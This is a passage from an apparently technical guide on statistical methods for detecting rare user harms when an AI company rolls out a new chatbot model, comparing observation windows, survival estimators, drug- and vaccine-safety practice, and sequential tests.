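The table gives the number of user-days in each group for every user who enters per day. It assumes a constant risk.

| Method | User-days per daily entrant | Variance of the pooled rate, relative to the open window |
|---|---|---|
| Open window | 105 | 1.00 |
| Cumulative windowed analysis | 77 | 1.36 |
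| Bounded window | 49 | 2.14 |
| Bounded window that also admits the day-8 cohort | 56 | 1.88 |

The open window's total is 14 + 13 + … + 1 days. The cumulative windowed analysis has eight cohorts with 7 days each and six with 1 to 6 days. The bounded window has seven cohorts with 7 days each, or eight if the software counts calendar days rather than full 24-hour periods.

For a double average, the ratio was only 1.23, because that metric weights every user equally, however few days of data they have. Under a bounded window, every user has 7 days, so averaging over users gives the same result as pooling. Under an open window, if the counts are Poisson and N users enter each group per day, the double average has a variance of 3.25λ/(196N), which is 1.74 times the pooled rate's variance of λ/(105N). The double average is therefore only as precise as a pooled rate from about 60N user-days, although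 the open window contains 105N. Multiplying 1.23 by 1.74 gives 2.14, the ratio for the pooled rate.

A company that chooses an open window to get more data on a rare harm should therefore pool the user-days, or it will lose most of the benefit of the extra data. The exception is a company that wants every user to count equally because late upgraders may face a different risk.

Faster adoption reduces the bounded window's data loss, but the loss remains large. If a third of the remaining users upgrade each day, then by day 14 the bounded window excludes only about 6 percent of the people who have upgraded, but it still discards 45 percent of the user-days, and its variance is 1.82 times the open window's. At this rate, most of the lost data comes from the second week of people who upgraded early.

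### The chance of detecting a doubling

Suppose 10,000 users enter each group every day, the old version causes 1 harm event per 100,000 user-days, and the new version causes 2. Assume reviewers have confirmed every event and missed none.

Pandey and colleagues describe an exact test for comparing two such counts. The analyst adds the events in both groups and calculates the chance that at least as many would fall in the treatment group if a fair coin toss decided the group for each event. Suppose the open window yields 21 events in the treatment group and 10 in the control group. The chance of at least 21 heads in 31 tosses is 3.5 percent, so a test with a 5 percent limit raises an alarm. If the bounded window yields 10 and 5, the ratio between the groups is almost the same. But the chance of at least 10 heads in 15 tosses is 15 percent, so the test raises no alarm.

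The table gives the power of a one-sided test at the 5 percent significance level, for both the exact test and the usual normal approximation.

| Method | Expected events, old version | Expected events, new version | Power, normal approximation | Power, exact test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open window | 10.5 | 21 | 59% | 53% |
| Cumulative windowed analysis | 7.7 | 15.4 | 48% | 41% |
| Bounded window | 4.9 | 9.8 | 36% | 27% |

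The exact test has less power because counts are whole numbers. With 15 events in total, for example, 11 in the treatment group are too few for an alarm, while 12 are stronger evidence than the 5 percent limit requires. The test's true false alarm rate is therefore below 5 percent. In this example it is about 3.3 percent with the open window and 2.3 percent with the bounded one, so the bounded window loses slightly more power because its counts are smaller.

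No method is good enough here, since even the open window misses the doubling almost half the time. By the normal approximation, 80 percent power would require about 18,000 entrants per group per day with an open window and about 38,000 with a bounded one.

A company could instead run the test longer. After k days, the bounded window has 7(k − 7) user-days per daily entrant, so it takes 22 days to reach the 105 that the open window has on day 14. The cumulative windowed analysis reaches 105 on day 18. But between days 14 and 22, the treatment group would use the new version for another 1.48 million user-days, and about 15 people would suffer a harm event that the old version would not have caused.

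The choice of window matters less when a harm is more common. Based on the published ChatGPT figures, GPT-5.4 Thinking appears to have given roughly 1 unsafe self-harm response per 10,000 user-days, ten times the rate in the example. At that rate, both windows would detect a doubling more than 99 percent of the time, but the open window would detect a 25 percent increase about 53 percent of the time and the bounded window about 32 percent. The bounded window's loss therefore matters most when the increase is near the limit of what the test can detect, and when events are very scarce, only large increases are near that limit.

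### When a test finds no harm events

Some harms are so rare that a test may contain none. If the new version causes 1 harm event per million user-days, the expected number of events in the treatment group is 1.05 with an open window and 0.49 with a bounded one. The chance of seeing none is 35 percent (e^(−1.05)) with the open window, 61 percent (e^(−0.49)) with the bounded window, and 46 percent with the cumulative windowed analysis.

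A count of zero doesn't show that the risk is zero, but it does limit how large the risk could plausibly be. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a simple formula to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After n patients without one, the upper 95 percent limit on the risk is about 3/n. This *rule of three* follows from the Poisson model. The analyst finds the rate at which a count of zero would have only a 5 percent chance:

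e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λt = ln 20 ≈ 3

With no events in 1.05 million user-days, the open window gives an upper limit of 2.9 events per million user-days. The bounded window, also with no events, has only 490,000 user-days and gives a limit of 6.1. A company that tells a regulator "we saw no harm" should therefore say how many user-days it observed.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, describes the rule as part of regulatory practice but warns that it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is, because 3/n is an upper limit rather than an estimate. Comparing two such limits is especially misleading. If the old model has caused no events in 49 million user-days and the new one none in 490,000, the new model's limit is 100 times higher only because it has had less use. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have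 been Observed* also criticizes the rule, because combining several of these pessimistic limits makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5 percent level.

How far a clean result should change someone's mind depends on how much more likely that result is if the model is safe than if it is dangerous (Kaur, 2026, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*). In one of Kaur's examples, a model responds harmfully to either 0.1 or 0.05 percent of prompts. A clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which is very weak evidence for the lower rate.

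Kaur's calculation also works for user-days. Suppose the new model causes either 1 or 2 harm events per million user-days. If a test finds no events, the odds of the higher rate fall to 35 percent of their earlier value with an open window, but only to 61 percent with a bounded one. If it finds one event, those odds fall by 30 percent with an open window, because the higher rate would produce an average of 2.1 events. They rise by 23 percent with a bounded window, where the average would be about one event at the higher rate and half an event at the lower one.

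Neither window allows a useful comparison between the two versions at these rates. The exact test needs at least five events to raise an alarm, and if there are exactly five, all must be in the treatment group. If the old version causes 1 event per million user-days and the new one causes 2, the test's power is about 2 percent with the open window and 0.2 percent with the bounded one. Williams and colleagues note a similar limit on their method, which tests a new model on past conversations. Under the Poisson model, a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million.

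Smaller counts also make it harder to discover unexpected kinds of harm. When planning their audit, Williams and colleagues assumed that it would detect any new type of failure that appeared at least 10 times in the sample. Suppose the new version causes an unfamiliar harm at a rate of 1 per 100,000 user-days, with 10,000 entrants a day. The chance of at least 10 examples in the treatment group is 60 percent with an open window and 3 percent with a bounded one. A company that uses a bounded window for its comparison can easily avoid this loss by letting reviewers also read conversations from outside the window.

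### Harms that fade or begin late

The open window's advantage depends on when harm occurs after the upgrade. An analyst can compare the methods by calculating the expected signal:

(T − C) / √(T + C)

T and C are the expected numbers of harm events in the treatment and control groups. The numerator is their difference, and the denominator is the standard error of that difference under the Poisson model. The table gives the signal in units of √(daily entrants × base rate), so the same figures apply to a test of any size. In each row, the new version doubles the harm rate during the stated period and has no effect at other times.

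| When the rate doubles | Day of analysis | Open window | Cumulative windowed analysis | Bounded window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every day after the upgrade | 14 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| Every day after the upgrade | 28 | 11.6 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| Only the first 7 days | 14 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| Only the first 7 days | 28 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| From the eighth day onward | 14 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| From the eighth day onward | 28 | 7.2 | 0 | 0 |

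With 10,000 entrants a day and a base rate of 1 per 100,000 user-days, the unit is √0.1, or 0.32, so the open window's expected signal of 5.9 units equals 1.87. An alarm requires an observed signal of about 1.64, so the expected signal must be about 2.5 to give 80 percent power.

If the harm lasts, the open window is the best choice, and its advantage grows as the test goes on. By day 28, it has 406 user-days per daily entrant, compared with 147 for the bounded window.

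If the harm is confined to the first week after a user upgrades, the cumulative windowed analysis is best. On day 14, it contains exactly the 77 user-days on which the new version is more dangerous. The open window adds 28 user-days on which the two versions are equally harmful, and events from those days only add noise. The bounded window avoids that noise but leaves out 28 of the 77 more dangerous user-days, because they belong to people who upgraded on days 8 to 14. On day 14, the bounded window loses more information by leaving out those user-days than the open window loses to noise.

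In a longer test, the bounded window's signal overtakes the open window's on day 18 if people keep upgrading at the same pace. After that, the open window's signal improves very slowly and can never exceed 7. If nobody new joins after day 14, the open window's signal falls from 4.5 on day 14 to 3.7 on day 28, while the bounded window's rises to 5.7. Ankargren and colleagues found the same loss of power for ordinary metrics.

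The noise matters much less when the new version causes a harm that used to be very rare. If the upgrade raises the rate tenfold during the first week, the open window's signal on day 14 is 3 percent weaker than the cumulative windowed analysis's signal. On day 28, the open and bounded windows have almost equal signals.

When a harm begins on a user's eighth day with the new version, even the open window has a weak signal on day 14, because only 28 of its 105 user-days fall on or after a user's eighth day. In the example with 10,000 entrants a day, the test would miss the harm more than 80 percent of the time.

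Williams and colleagues used another kind of window to check their predictions for GPT-5.4, measuring misbehaviour in conversations between 7 and 21 days after its release. For people who started using the model at once, this skips the first week and covers the next two. It suits a company that wants to know how a model behaves once the launch is over, but it would largely miss a harm confined to people's first few days with the model.

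A company rarely knows in advance which of these patterns a harm will follow. It can collect data with an open window and report events from users' first seven days separately from later ones. The early events are the data for the cumulative windowed analysis, and the later ones show whether harm is appearing late. The company should choose its main test before it looks at the results, because running several tests and reporting the most alarming result would produce extra false alarms.

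### When a few users suffer most of the harm

The Poisson model fails when harm events come in clusters. The simplest cluster is a conversation where the model gives several harmful responses in a row. Pandey and colleagues describe the same problem in cloud computing, where one broken computer takes down all the virtual machines running on it. If every incident produces exactly three events, the expected count triples, but the variance is nine times as high. A test that treated those events as independent would have a false alarm rate of about 17 percent instead of 5 percent.

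This kind of cluster affects both windows equally, so the bounded variance is still 2.14 times the open variance. The analyst can remove the problem by counting harmful conversations instead of harmful responses, or keep the test and set a stricter cutoff for an alarm. Pandey and colleagues prove that changing the assumed distribution of a one-sided test doesn't alter its trade-off between false alarms and missed harms, so the analyst only needs to find the right cutoff. Because everyone in the control group uses the same version, comparing random halves of the group would show how often a given cutoff raises a false alarm.

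Clusters of harm that build up over many days do change the comparison between windows. They occur when the same people are harmed repeatedly, which is plausible for chatbots. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) found that most conversations contained little emotional content, but a small number of users showed strong emotional cues in a large share of theirs. In *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh studied more than 500,000 public ChatGPT conversations in English and found that heavy users dominated the writing of fiction, including erotica. One person asked for versions of the same story in more than 30 conversations. If a company's definition of harm covered some of these stories, a single user could produce dozens of events.

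Drug trials face the same problem with patients who relapse repeatedly. Tang (2017), in *Sample size for comparing negative binomial rates in noninferiority and equivalence trials*, uses a *negative binomial model*, which gives each person their own event rate. The parameter κ measures how much those rates vary between people, and κ = 0 gives the Poisson model. For one group, the variance of the pooled rate becomes:

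[λ Σt + κλ² Σt²] / (Σt)²

Here t is the number of days the analyst observes each user, and the sums cover all users in the group. The second term grows with the square of t, so it is largest for users observed for a long time. The open window lasts 14 days for some users, while the bounded window stops at 7.

To see what κ means, suppose only 1 user in 10,000 is ever at risk and the overall rate is 1 harm event per 100,000 user-days. Each at-risk user then suffers harm about once every 10 days. With 10,000 entrants a day, the open window has about 14 at-risk users in each group and the bounded window about 7. One group might get several more of them than the other by chance, and observing the same users for longer would not correct the imbalance.

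In this case, κλ is almost exactly the daily harm rate of a person at risk, and that rate determines how much the clustering matters. The table gives the bounded window's variance as a multiple of the open window's, for both the pooled rate and a negative binomial regression, using Tang's variance formula.

| How often a person at risk suffers harm | Pooled rate | Negative binomial regression |
|---|---|---|
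| Almost never more than once | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| Once every 100 days | 2.09 | 2.09 |
| Once every 10 days | 1.85 | 1.92 |
| Every day | 1.61 | 1.91 |

With the pooled rate, the ratio of the bounded window's variance to the open window's falls towards 1.55 as clustering gets stronger. Much of that fall comes from the metric, because a pooled rate gives a heavily affected user's fourteenth day as much weight as the first, although it adds little new information. Negative binomial regression gives less weight to long-observed users, so the open window benefits more from having twice as many people. With this regression, the bounded window's variance is about 1.9 times the open window's even when clustering is severe.

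This matters only if harm recurs often. Under this model, the correlation between a user's harm counts on two different days is κλ/(1 + κλ). The YouTube experiments that Li and Yu analysed imply a correlation of about 0.11 for crashes. For harms, the same correlation would mean that a person at risk suffers harm about once every 8 days. Harm could recur that often for someone who confides in a chatbot every evening, but it's unlikely to for harms such as a single piece of dangerous medical advice.

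Ignoring the clusters causes a larger error with an open window than with a bounded one. If people at risk suffer harm every 10 days, the true variance exceeds the Poisson model's prediction by 97 percent with an open window and 70 percent with a bounded one. A test designed to have a 5 percent false alarm rate would then have an actual rate of about 12 percent with the open window and 10 percent with the bounded one.

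A common remedy is to multiply the Poisson variance by a constant, but this works poorly when people have different amounts of observation time. Tang simulated trials in which patients enrolled on different dates and the study ended for everyone on the same day, as it does with an open window. With the constant correction, the false alarm rate was between 3 and 4 percent in every case, instead of the intended 2.5 percent. With negative binomial regression, it never exceeded 2.8 percent for comparisons of rate ratios. Tang also warns that planning a trial as if everyone had the average observation time can make the trial much too small.

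These results may not hold for very rare harms. Tang's control patients averaged 0.6 or 0.9 events a year, and most were observed for years, so the simulations had many more events from which to estimate κ than a test with a dozen harm events would. The company could estimate κ beforehand from months of logs on the old version, by checking how often a person who has suffered one harm event suffers another. It could also repeat the comparison, leaving out a different affected user each time. If the result depends on one person, the company should read that person's conversations before deciding whether the new model is more dangerous.

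## Can late upgraders be kept in the analysis without bias?

Late upgraders can stay in the analysis without bias if they face the same risk as early upgraders on each day after upgrading. An analyst can then use every user's data to estimate the risk of harm in a user's first seven days, which is what a bounded window measures. In the running example, this estimate has about a third less variance than the bounded window's. The methods come from medicine, where patients also enter a study on different dates.

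*Kaplan–Meier Estimator*, a reference article on the best-known of these methods, uses data from a trial of patients with liver cirrhosis. Hospitals in Copenhagen recruited them between 1962 and 1969, and the study closed on 1 October 1974. Follow-up could therefore last about 12 years for patients who joined in 1962 but less than five for those who joined at the end of 1969. A ten-year bounded window would have excluded everyone who joined after October 1964. The article instead uses all 138 men in the placebo group and estimates ten-year survival at 18.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval 9.7 to 29.3).

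Under European guidelines, a drug side effect is "rare" if it affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients. A harm that occurs once per 100,000 user-days would affect about 1.4 in 10,000 users over 14 days, so it would also count as rare.

### Censoring and competing events

*Censoring* happens when observation stops while a person could still come to harm. Ending an upgrade test censors every user who has not yet been harmed, and late upgraders will have been observed for the fewest days.

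A *competing event* prevents the harm from happening or from being recorded. Death is a medical example. In *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)*, Stegherr, Schmoor and colleagues (2021) also count withdrawing or stopping treatment for reasons related to the illness or the drug, because doctors then usually stop recording side effects.

| What happens to the user | How to treat it |
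|---|---|
| The test ends on schedule | Censoring |
| The user leaves the service for good | Competing event |
| The company bans the user | Competing event |
| The user returns to the old model | Depends on the estimand |
| The user is inactive for a few days | Neither, since the user may come back |

Returning to the old model is a competing event if the company wants to know how often people come to harm while using the new one. If it wants to know what happens to everyone who gets the upgrade, it should keep counting harms after people switch back. Stegherr and colleagues note that drug researchers need records from after patients stop treatment to answer the second question. An AI company can do this more easily because its logs continue when a user changes models.

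The conversation that leads to a ban may also contain a harmful answer. The analyst should count that harm because it occurred before the ban.

### Four estimators, step by step

Suppose 100 users start using a new model. On the first day, 10 suffer harm and 20 leave for good. The test then ends for another 20 because they upgraded late. The remaining 50 continue, and on the second day 5 suffer harm and 10 leave. These rates are far too high for a real AI product, but they keep the arithmetic simple. The analyst wants the probability that a user suffers harm within two days.

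The *incidence proportion* is the number of people harmed divided by the number who started, here 15/100, or 15 percent. It assumes that the analyst observed everyone for both days, so the 20 late upgraders count as unharmed on the second day, although nobody knows what would have happened to them.

The *incidence density* divides the number of people harmed by the time they were at risk. If anyone who suffers harm or leaves contributes half of that day, the group has 127.5 user-days, and the rate is 15/127.5, or 0.118 per user-day. The usual conversion to a probability is:

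Risk = 1 − e^(−rate × days)

This gives 21 percent. It assumes a constant *hazard*, the rate of harm among people still at risk. It also treats the people who left as if they could still come to harm.

The *Kaplan–Meier estimator* lets the hazard change. For each day j, it takes the number harmed, d, and the number under observation at the start of the day, r. It then multiplies the daily chances of escaping harm:

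Chance of no harm = (1 − d₁/r₁) × (1 − d₂/r₂) × …

In the example, this is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the risk is 19 percent. The calculation is equivalent to sharing each censored person's weight equally among those still under observation. That is reasonable for the 20 late upgraders, whose second day would probably have resembled other people's. But the estimator treats people who left the same way, so it overestimates the risk.

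The *Aalen–Johansen estimator* corrects this. It multiplies each day's risk by the chance of reaching that day without either coming to harm or leaving, then adds up the results. Everyone reaches the first day, and 70 percent get past it:

Risk = 1 × 10/100 + 0.7 × 5/50 = 17 percent

We can check the answer by counting the harms that would have occurred if the test had continued for the 20 late upgraders. In that case, 70 people would have started the second day. At the same 10 percent risk, 7 of them would have been harmed, making 17 in all.

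A risk calculated from the incidence density can also account for competing events. If a is the rate of harm and b the rate of leaving, the risk of harm over t days is a/(a + b) × (1 − e^(−(a + b)t)). This formula also gives 17 percent here, because neither rate changes between the two days.

| Estimator | Result | Allows for the end of the test | Allows for people leaving | Assumes constant hazards |
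|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidence proportion | 15% | No | Yes | No |
| Incidence density | 21% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Incidence density with competing events | 17% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kaplan–Meier | 19% | Yes | No | No |
| Aalen–Johansen | 17% | Yes | Yes | No |

Every measure except the incidence proportion also assumes *independent censoring*, meaning that people whose observation has ended would have faced the same risk afterwards as those still under observation.

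The Kaplan–Meier and Aalen–Johansen estimates are nearly the same when hardly any users leave. They differ more when many leave, especially if users leave one version at a higher rate. Suppose both models carry the same small daily risk of harm, but 5 percent of users leave the old one each day and only 2 percent leave the new one. The Kaplan–Meier estimator correctly shows equal risk for people who stay, while the Aalen–Johansen estimator correctly shows that about 20 percent more people come to harm on the new model over 14 days, because more of them are still using it.

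### What the SAVVY project found

Nine drug companies and three academic institutions formed the SAVVY project to measure how much these choices matter in real trials. The academic researchers wrote the programs, and the organizations holding the data ran them and returned only summary results. The project covered 186 types of adverse event in 17 randomized trials, 12 of which concerned cancer. Median follow-up in the experimental treatment groups was about two and a half years.

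Nobody knows the true risk in a real trial, so the researchers used the Aalen–Johansen estimate as their benchmark. Stegherr and colleagues studied only the experimental groups. Rufibach, Stegherr and colleagues (2020) compared the experimental and control groups in a companion paper with the same main title. A value of 1 in the table means an estimator agreed with the benchmark on average.

| Estimator | Risk in the experimental group, relative to benchmark | Risk ratio between groups, relative to benchmark |
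|---|---|---|
| Incidence proportion | 0.97 | 0.997 |
| Incidence density | 2.10 | 0.73 |
| Incidence density with competing events | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| Kaplan–Meier | 1.21 | 0.84 |

For some types of event, the errors were much larger than the averages. The incidence proportion was as low as a third of the benchmark, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate was as high as five times the benchmark.

Errors in the two groups don't reliably cancel out. Control patients had more competing events, so the Kaplan–Meier estimator overestimated their risk by 32 percent on average, compared with 19 percent for patients on the experimental treatment. This made new treatments look safer by comparison than they were. When the researchers sorted the evidence into four categories, from no effect to a major one, using the Kaplan–Meier estimator instead of the benchmark changed the category for 40 of 155 types of event.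 For eight of those, the Kaplan–Meier estimates showed no effect where the benchmark showed a major one.

The incidence proportion did much better, changing the category for 17 of 156 types. But its risk ratio was still almost three times the benchmark in the worst case, and Stegherr (2025), in a talk on the project, warns that bias "does not cancel out" between groups. Rufibach, Beyersmann and colleagues (2024), in the project's published summary, recommend the Aalen–Johansen estimator whenever follow-up varies or competing events occur. Rufibach and colleagues reviewed six official guidelines on reporting drug safety, and none discussed competing events.

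### Why an upgrade test is different

The incidence proportion performed well in SAVVY largely because there was little censoring, which it handles poorly. On average, competing events ended observation for 53 percent of patients and censoring for only 32 percent. An upgrade test has the opposite pattern. In the running example, nobody leaves, and the test ends before 13 of the 14 cohorts complete 14 days.

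The average user contributes 7.5 days, so the share of users harmed is 7.5/14 of the 14-day risk, an underestimate of 46 percent. SAVVY contains a similar case, in which censoring affected 63 percent of 752 patients. The incidence proportion was 5.9 percent, 47 percent below the benchmark of 10.9 percent.

This error largely cancels in a ratio between randomized groups with equal follow-up. Suppose the old version harms 14 in 100,000 users over 14 days and the new one harms 28. The test would show about 7.5 and 15, so the ratio is still 2, but the difference shrinks from 14 extra people harmed per 100,000 to about 7.5.

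Even the ratio is wrong if the effect changes with time since the upgrade. If the new version doubles the risk only during a user's first seven days, the true 14-day ratio is 1.5, but the measured ratio of the shares harmed is 1.73, because the test contains far more early days than late ones. If the new version doubles the risk only from the eighth day, the true ratio is still 1.5, but the measured ratio is 1.27.

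The events in SAVVY were also much more common. All but 12 of the 186 types of event affected at least 1 percent of patients, and the median risk was 9 percent, hundreds of times higher than in the example above. The biases don't depend on how common the events are, but estimates are less precise when events are rare.

### What flexibility costs

Estimating the 14-day risk without assuming a constant hazard is expensive, because only people who upgraded on day 1 are under observation for all 14 days. Let N users enter each group per day, and let λ be the true daily risk. For a rare harm, the Kaplan–Meier estimate is almost the sum of 14 daily risks. On the first day after the upgrade, 14N users are under observation, and on the fourteenth only N are. The variance is therefore:

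λ/(14N) + λ/(13N) + … + λ/N = 3.25λ/N

If the hazard is constant, the analyst can pool all 105N user-days and multiply the daily rate by 14. The variance of this estimate is 14² × λ/(105N), or 1.87λ/N. The flexible estimate has 1.74 times that variance, so it needs 74 percent more users for the same precision. *Asymptotic Relative Efficiency of Parametric and Nonparametric Survival Estimators* (Nemes, 2023) examines this loss of efficiency more generally.

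The cost almost disappears for the 7-day risk, because at least eight cohorts are under observation on each of the first seven days.

| Quantity | Method | Variance, in units of λ/N |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day risk | Constant rate, 105 user-days per daily entrant | 1.87 |
| 14-day risk | Kaplan–Meier | 3.25 |
| 7-day risk | Bounded window | 1.00 |
| 7-day risk | Kaplan–Meier, all cohorts | 0.66 |
| 7-day risk | Constant rate, 77 user-days per daily entrant | 0.64 |

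For the 7-day risk, the Kaplan–Meier estimator uses the same data as a cumulative windowed analysis but weights the days so that incomplete windows don't bias the result. Its variance is 34 percent lower than the bounded window's. A company measuring first-week risk therefore has little reason to discard late upgraders, unless it suspects they differ from early ones.

Estimates for the last few days can be erratic when harm is rare. One event on a user's fourteenth day adds 1/N to the estimated risk, 14 times as much as an event on the first day. In the SAVVY trials, one type of event affected only 3 of 274 patients, an incidence proportion of 1.1 percent. The Aalen–Johansen estimate was 3.7 percent and the Kaplan–Meier estimate was 20.8 percent, presumably because at least one event occurred when few patients were still under observation.

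Qian, Tian and Uno (2026), in *Parametric inference for the average hazard approach in time-to-event analysis*, study this problem in a breast cancer trial. In one subgroup of 128 patients, only four were still at risk after 12 months, although the other groups had more than two years of follow-up. They fit a smooth curve to the hazard and extend it past the end of the data. This works if the curve has the right shape, but a dozen harm events would hardly be enough to check that. It is safer to end the estimate while several cohorts are still under observation.

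Qian and colleagues also point out that an ordinary incidence rate depends on when people enter and leave observation, unless the hazard is constant. They use the *average hazard*, which is the risk over a fixed period divided by the average time people spend free of harm in that period. For a rare harm, this is almost exactly the Kaplan–Meier risk divided by the number of days in the period.

When an upgrade caused 4 extra harm events per 1,000 user-days, an open window gave an estimate of 2.9 if the extra events occurred only in users' first week and 1.1 if they began on the eighth day. In both cases, the average hazard over 14 days rises by about 2 events per 1,000 user-days, regardless of how quickly people upgrade.

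### When late upgraders face a different risk

Independent censoring fails when people's risk is related to the upgrade date they choose. Suppose again that people who upgrade earlier have a harm rate of r, and those who upgrade on days 8 to 14 have a rate of 3r.

| Quantity | True average over all users | Kaplan–Meier | Bounded window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-day risk | 14r | 11.8r | 7r |
| 14-day risk | 28r | 18.8r | No estimate |

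The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the 7-day risk is 16 percent too low, though still much closer to the true risk than the bounded window's estimate. The 14-day estimate is a third too low because nobody who upgraded late is observed after the seventh day, so the method relies on data from early upgraders for that period. The daily risk also appears to fall from 2r to r, although nobody's risk has changed, and a company could mistake this for users learning to handle the new model.

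The analyst can correct the 7-day estimate by calculating the risk separately for early and late upgraders, then averaging the two, weighted by each group's share of all users. This gives 14r, but the variance is high because only one late cohort completes a seventh day. This method can't correct the 14-day estimate because it would require data on late upgraders' second week, which the company can get only by extending the test.

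### Removing the weekend bias

Calendar effects need a separate adjustment. In a test that starts on a Monday, replacing the double average with a pooled rate only halves the open window's weekend bias, from 0.19 to 0.095 of the extra weekend effect.

An analyst who breaks results down by date, as Mahmoudzadeh and colleagues advise, can also recombine them in a way that removes the rest of the bias. She calculates the harm rate in each group for each day of the week, subtracts the control rate from the treatment rate, and gives each of the seven differences the same weight:

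Effect = (1/7) × Σ (T_w − C_w)

T_w and C_w are the two groups' pooled harm rates on day of the week w. Weekends now get exactly 2/7 of the weight, no matter how many people upgraded just before a weekend. Both groups must have the same weights, as in the stratified analyses that Qian and colleagues describe, so that they are compared over the same mix of days.

In the running example, the test has 9 Monday user-days per daily entrant, 11 Tuesday ones, and so on up to 21 Sunday ones. Adjusting for this by giving the seven days equal weight raises the variance by only 8 percent.

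| Method | Weekend share | Bias, as a share of the weekend effect | Variance relative to the open pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open window, double average | 0.48 | 0.19 | 1.74 |
| Open window, pooled rate | 0.38 | 0.095 | 1.00 |
| Open window, equal weekday weights | 0.29 | 0 | 1.08 |
| Bounded window | 0.29 | 0 | 2.14 |

A bounded window also removes this bias, but its variance is about twice as high. When harms are rare, the analyst should average differences instead of ratios, because a weekday with no harm events in the control group has no usable ratio.

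Weekday weights don't correct for changes in risk after the upgrade, and weekends can bias the Kaplan–Meier estimator. In a test that starts on a Monday, everyone who reaches a fourteenth day reaches it on the final Sunday. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the 14-day risk therefore gives weekends a share of 0.48, the same as the double average. For the 7-day risk, the share is 0.36, which leaves a bias of about 0.07 times the weekend effect.

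If the new version's effect may vary with both the day of the week and the number of days since the upgrade, the analyst can include both in a regression. The simplest such regression assumes that the weekend effect is the same in a user's first week as in the second. A dozen harm events are too few to check that assumption, so the company should report how much the answer changes when it leaves out either adjustment.

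### How vaccine researchers choose a window

These methods need an end date, and a 7-day limit is mostly a business convention. Vaccine safety researchers instead choose a *risk window*, the period after a dose in which they would expect a particular harm if the vaccine caused it. They base it on biology and on earlier cases:

- Severe allergic reactions usually begin within minutes or hours, so the window may be a single day.
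- Seizures caused by fever after a measles vaccine are most likely about 7 to 10 days after the dose, once the weakened virus has had time to multiply. A window covering only the first three days would miss them.
- Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, can take weeks to appear, and researchers commonly use a window of 42 days.

A poorly chosen window can hide a real harm. Suppose a vaccine doubles a risk for exactly seven days, and researchers compare equal numbers of vaccinated and unvaccinated people. The signal is the expected difference in cases divided by its standard error. A 3-day window gives about two-thirds of the signal of a 7-day window because it misses most of the extra cases. A 42-day window includes all of them but gives slightly less than half the signal because it adds five weeks of unrelated cases.

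Risk windows can also be used when there is no unvaccinated group for comparison. During the rollout of COVID-19 mRNA vaccines, US researchers compared people 1 to 21 days after a dose with people who, on the same calendar dates, were 22 to 42 days after theirs. A company that had moved everyone to a new model over several weeks could compare recent and earlier upgraders in the same way. The comparison would reveal harm concentrated soon after the upgrade if the two groups were otherwise alike. It would miss a permanent increase in risk, since both groups would face it equally.

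An AI company could also set a different window for each harm. Distress at losing a familiar chatbot personality probably needs a window of a few days. Dangerous medical advice has no obvious timing, so the whole test is a sensible window. Growing dependence may need a month or more, which means a longer test. These choices have much weaker evidence behind them than the vaccine windows do, but a company could improve them by recording how many days after the upgrade each confirmed harm occurred and using that record to plan the next test.

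The company has to fix both the main test and the windows before it sees the results, because a window drawn around a chance cluster of harm events would make a harmless model look dangerous.

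## How can harms be detected while the rollout is still under way?

A company can check for harm every day, or after every harm event, and stop the rollout once the evidence is strong enough. This requires a *sequential test*, because an ordinary test raises too many false alarms when it is repeated. In the running example, the company would typically detect a lasting doubling of a rare harm about two weeks sooner with an open window than with a bounded one.

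### Why repeated checks mislead

An ordinary test with a 5 percent significance level has a 5 percent false alarm rate only if the analyst runs it once. If she tests two separate weeks of data from two equally harmful models, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10 percent. Daily checks of a growing dataset reuse earlier data, so the risk rises more slowly, but it keeps rising. Lindon and Malek point out that someone who keeps collecting data until an ordinary test gives a significant result is certain to get one eventually.

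Netflix's developers had been repeating ordinary statistical tests as data arrived to catch faults early, but this can raise false alarms that send developers looking for faults that don't exist. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) simulated 100 comparisons between two identical versions and ran each test after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two ordinary tests with a 5 percent limit on false alarms raised them in 64 and 57 of the 100 comparisons. The paper's sequential test raised none.

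### A test for a doubled rate

If both groups have the same number of user-days, the next harm event has a 1/2 chance of coming from the treatment group when the versions are equally harmful, and a 2/3 chance when the new version doubles the harm rate.

A *likelihood-ratio test* compares these two possibilities. The evidence starts at 1. Each new-version event multiplies it by (2/3)/(1/2), or 4/3, and each old-version event multiplies it by (1/3)/(1/2), or 2/3. After T events in the treatment group and C in the control group:

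Evidence = (4/3)ᵀ × (2/3)ᶜ

The alarm sounds when the evidence reaches 20, which keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5 percent. If the versions are equally harmful, the average multiplier is (4/3 + 2/3)/2 = 1, so the evidence behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and quits on reaching $20 can succeed at most 1 time in 20, because otherwise she would finish with more than $1 on average. The limit holds however often the evidence is checked. For any other false alarm limit u, the threshold is 1/u.

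A test that can be checked at any time needs stronger evidence to raise an alarm than a single test planned for a fixed day. With 21 events in the treatment group and 10 in the control group, its evidence is only 7.3, too low for an alarm, although a single exact test planned for that day would have raised one. The earliest it can raise an alarm is after 11 events, all in the treatment group.

If the new version really doubles the rate, the logarithm of the evidence rises by an average of 0.0566 per event:

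(2/3) × ln(4/3) + (1/3) × ln(2/3) ≈ 0.0566

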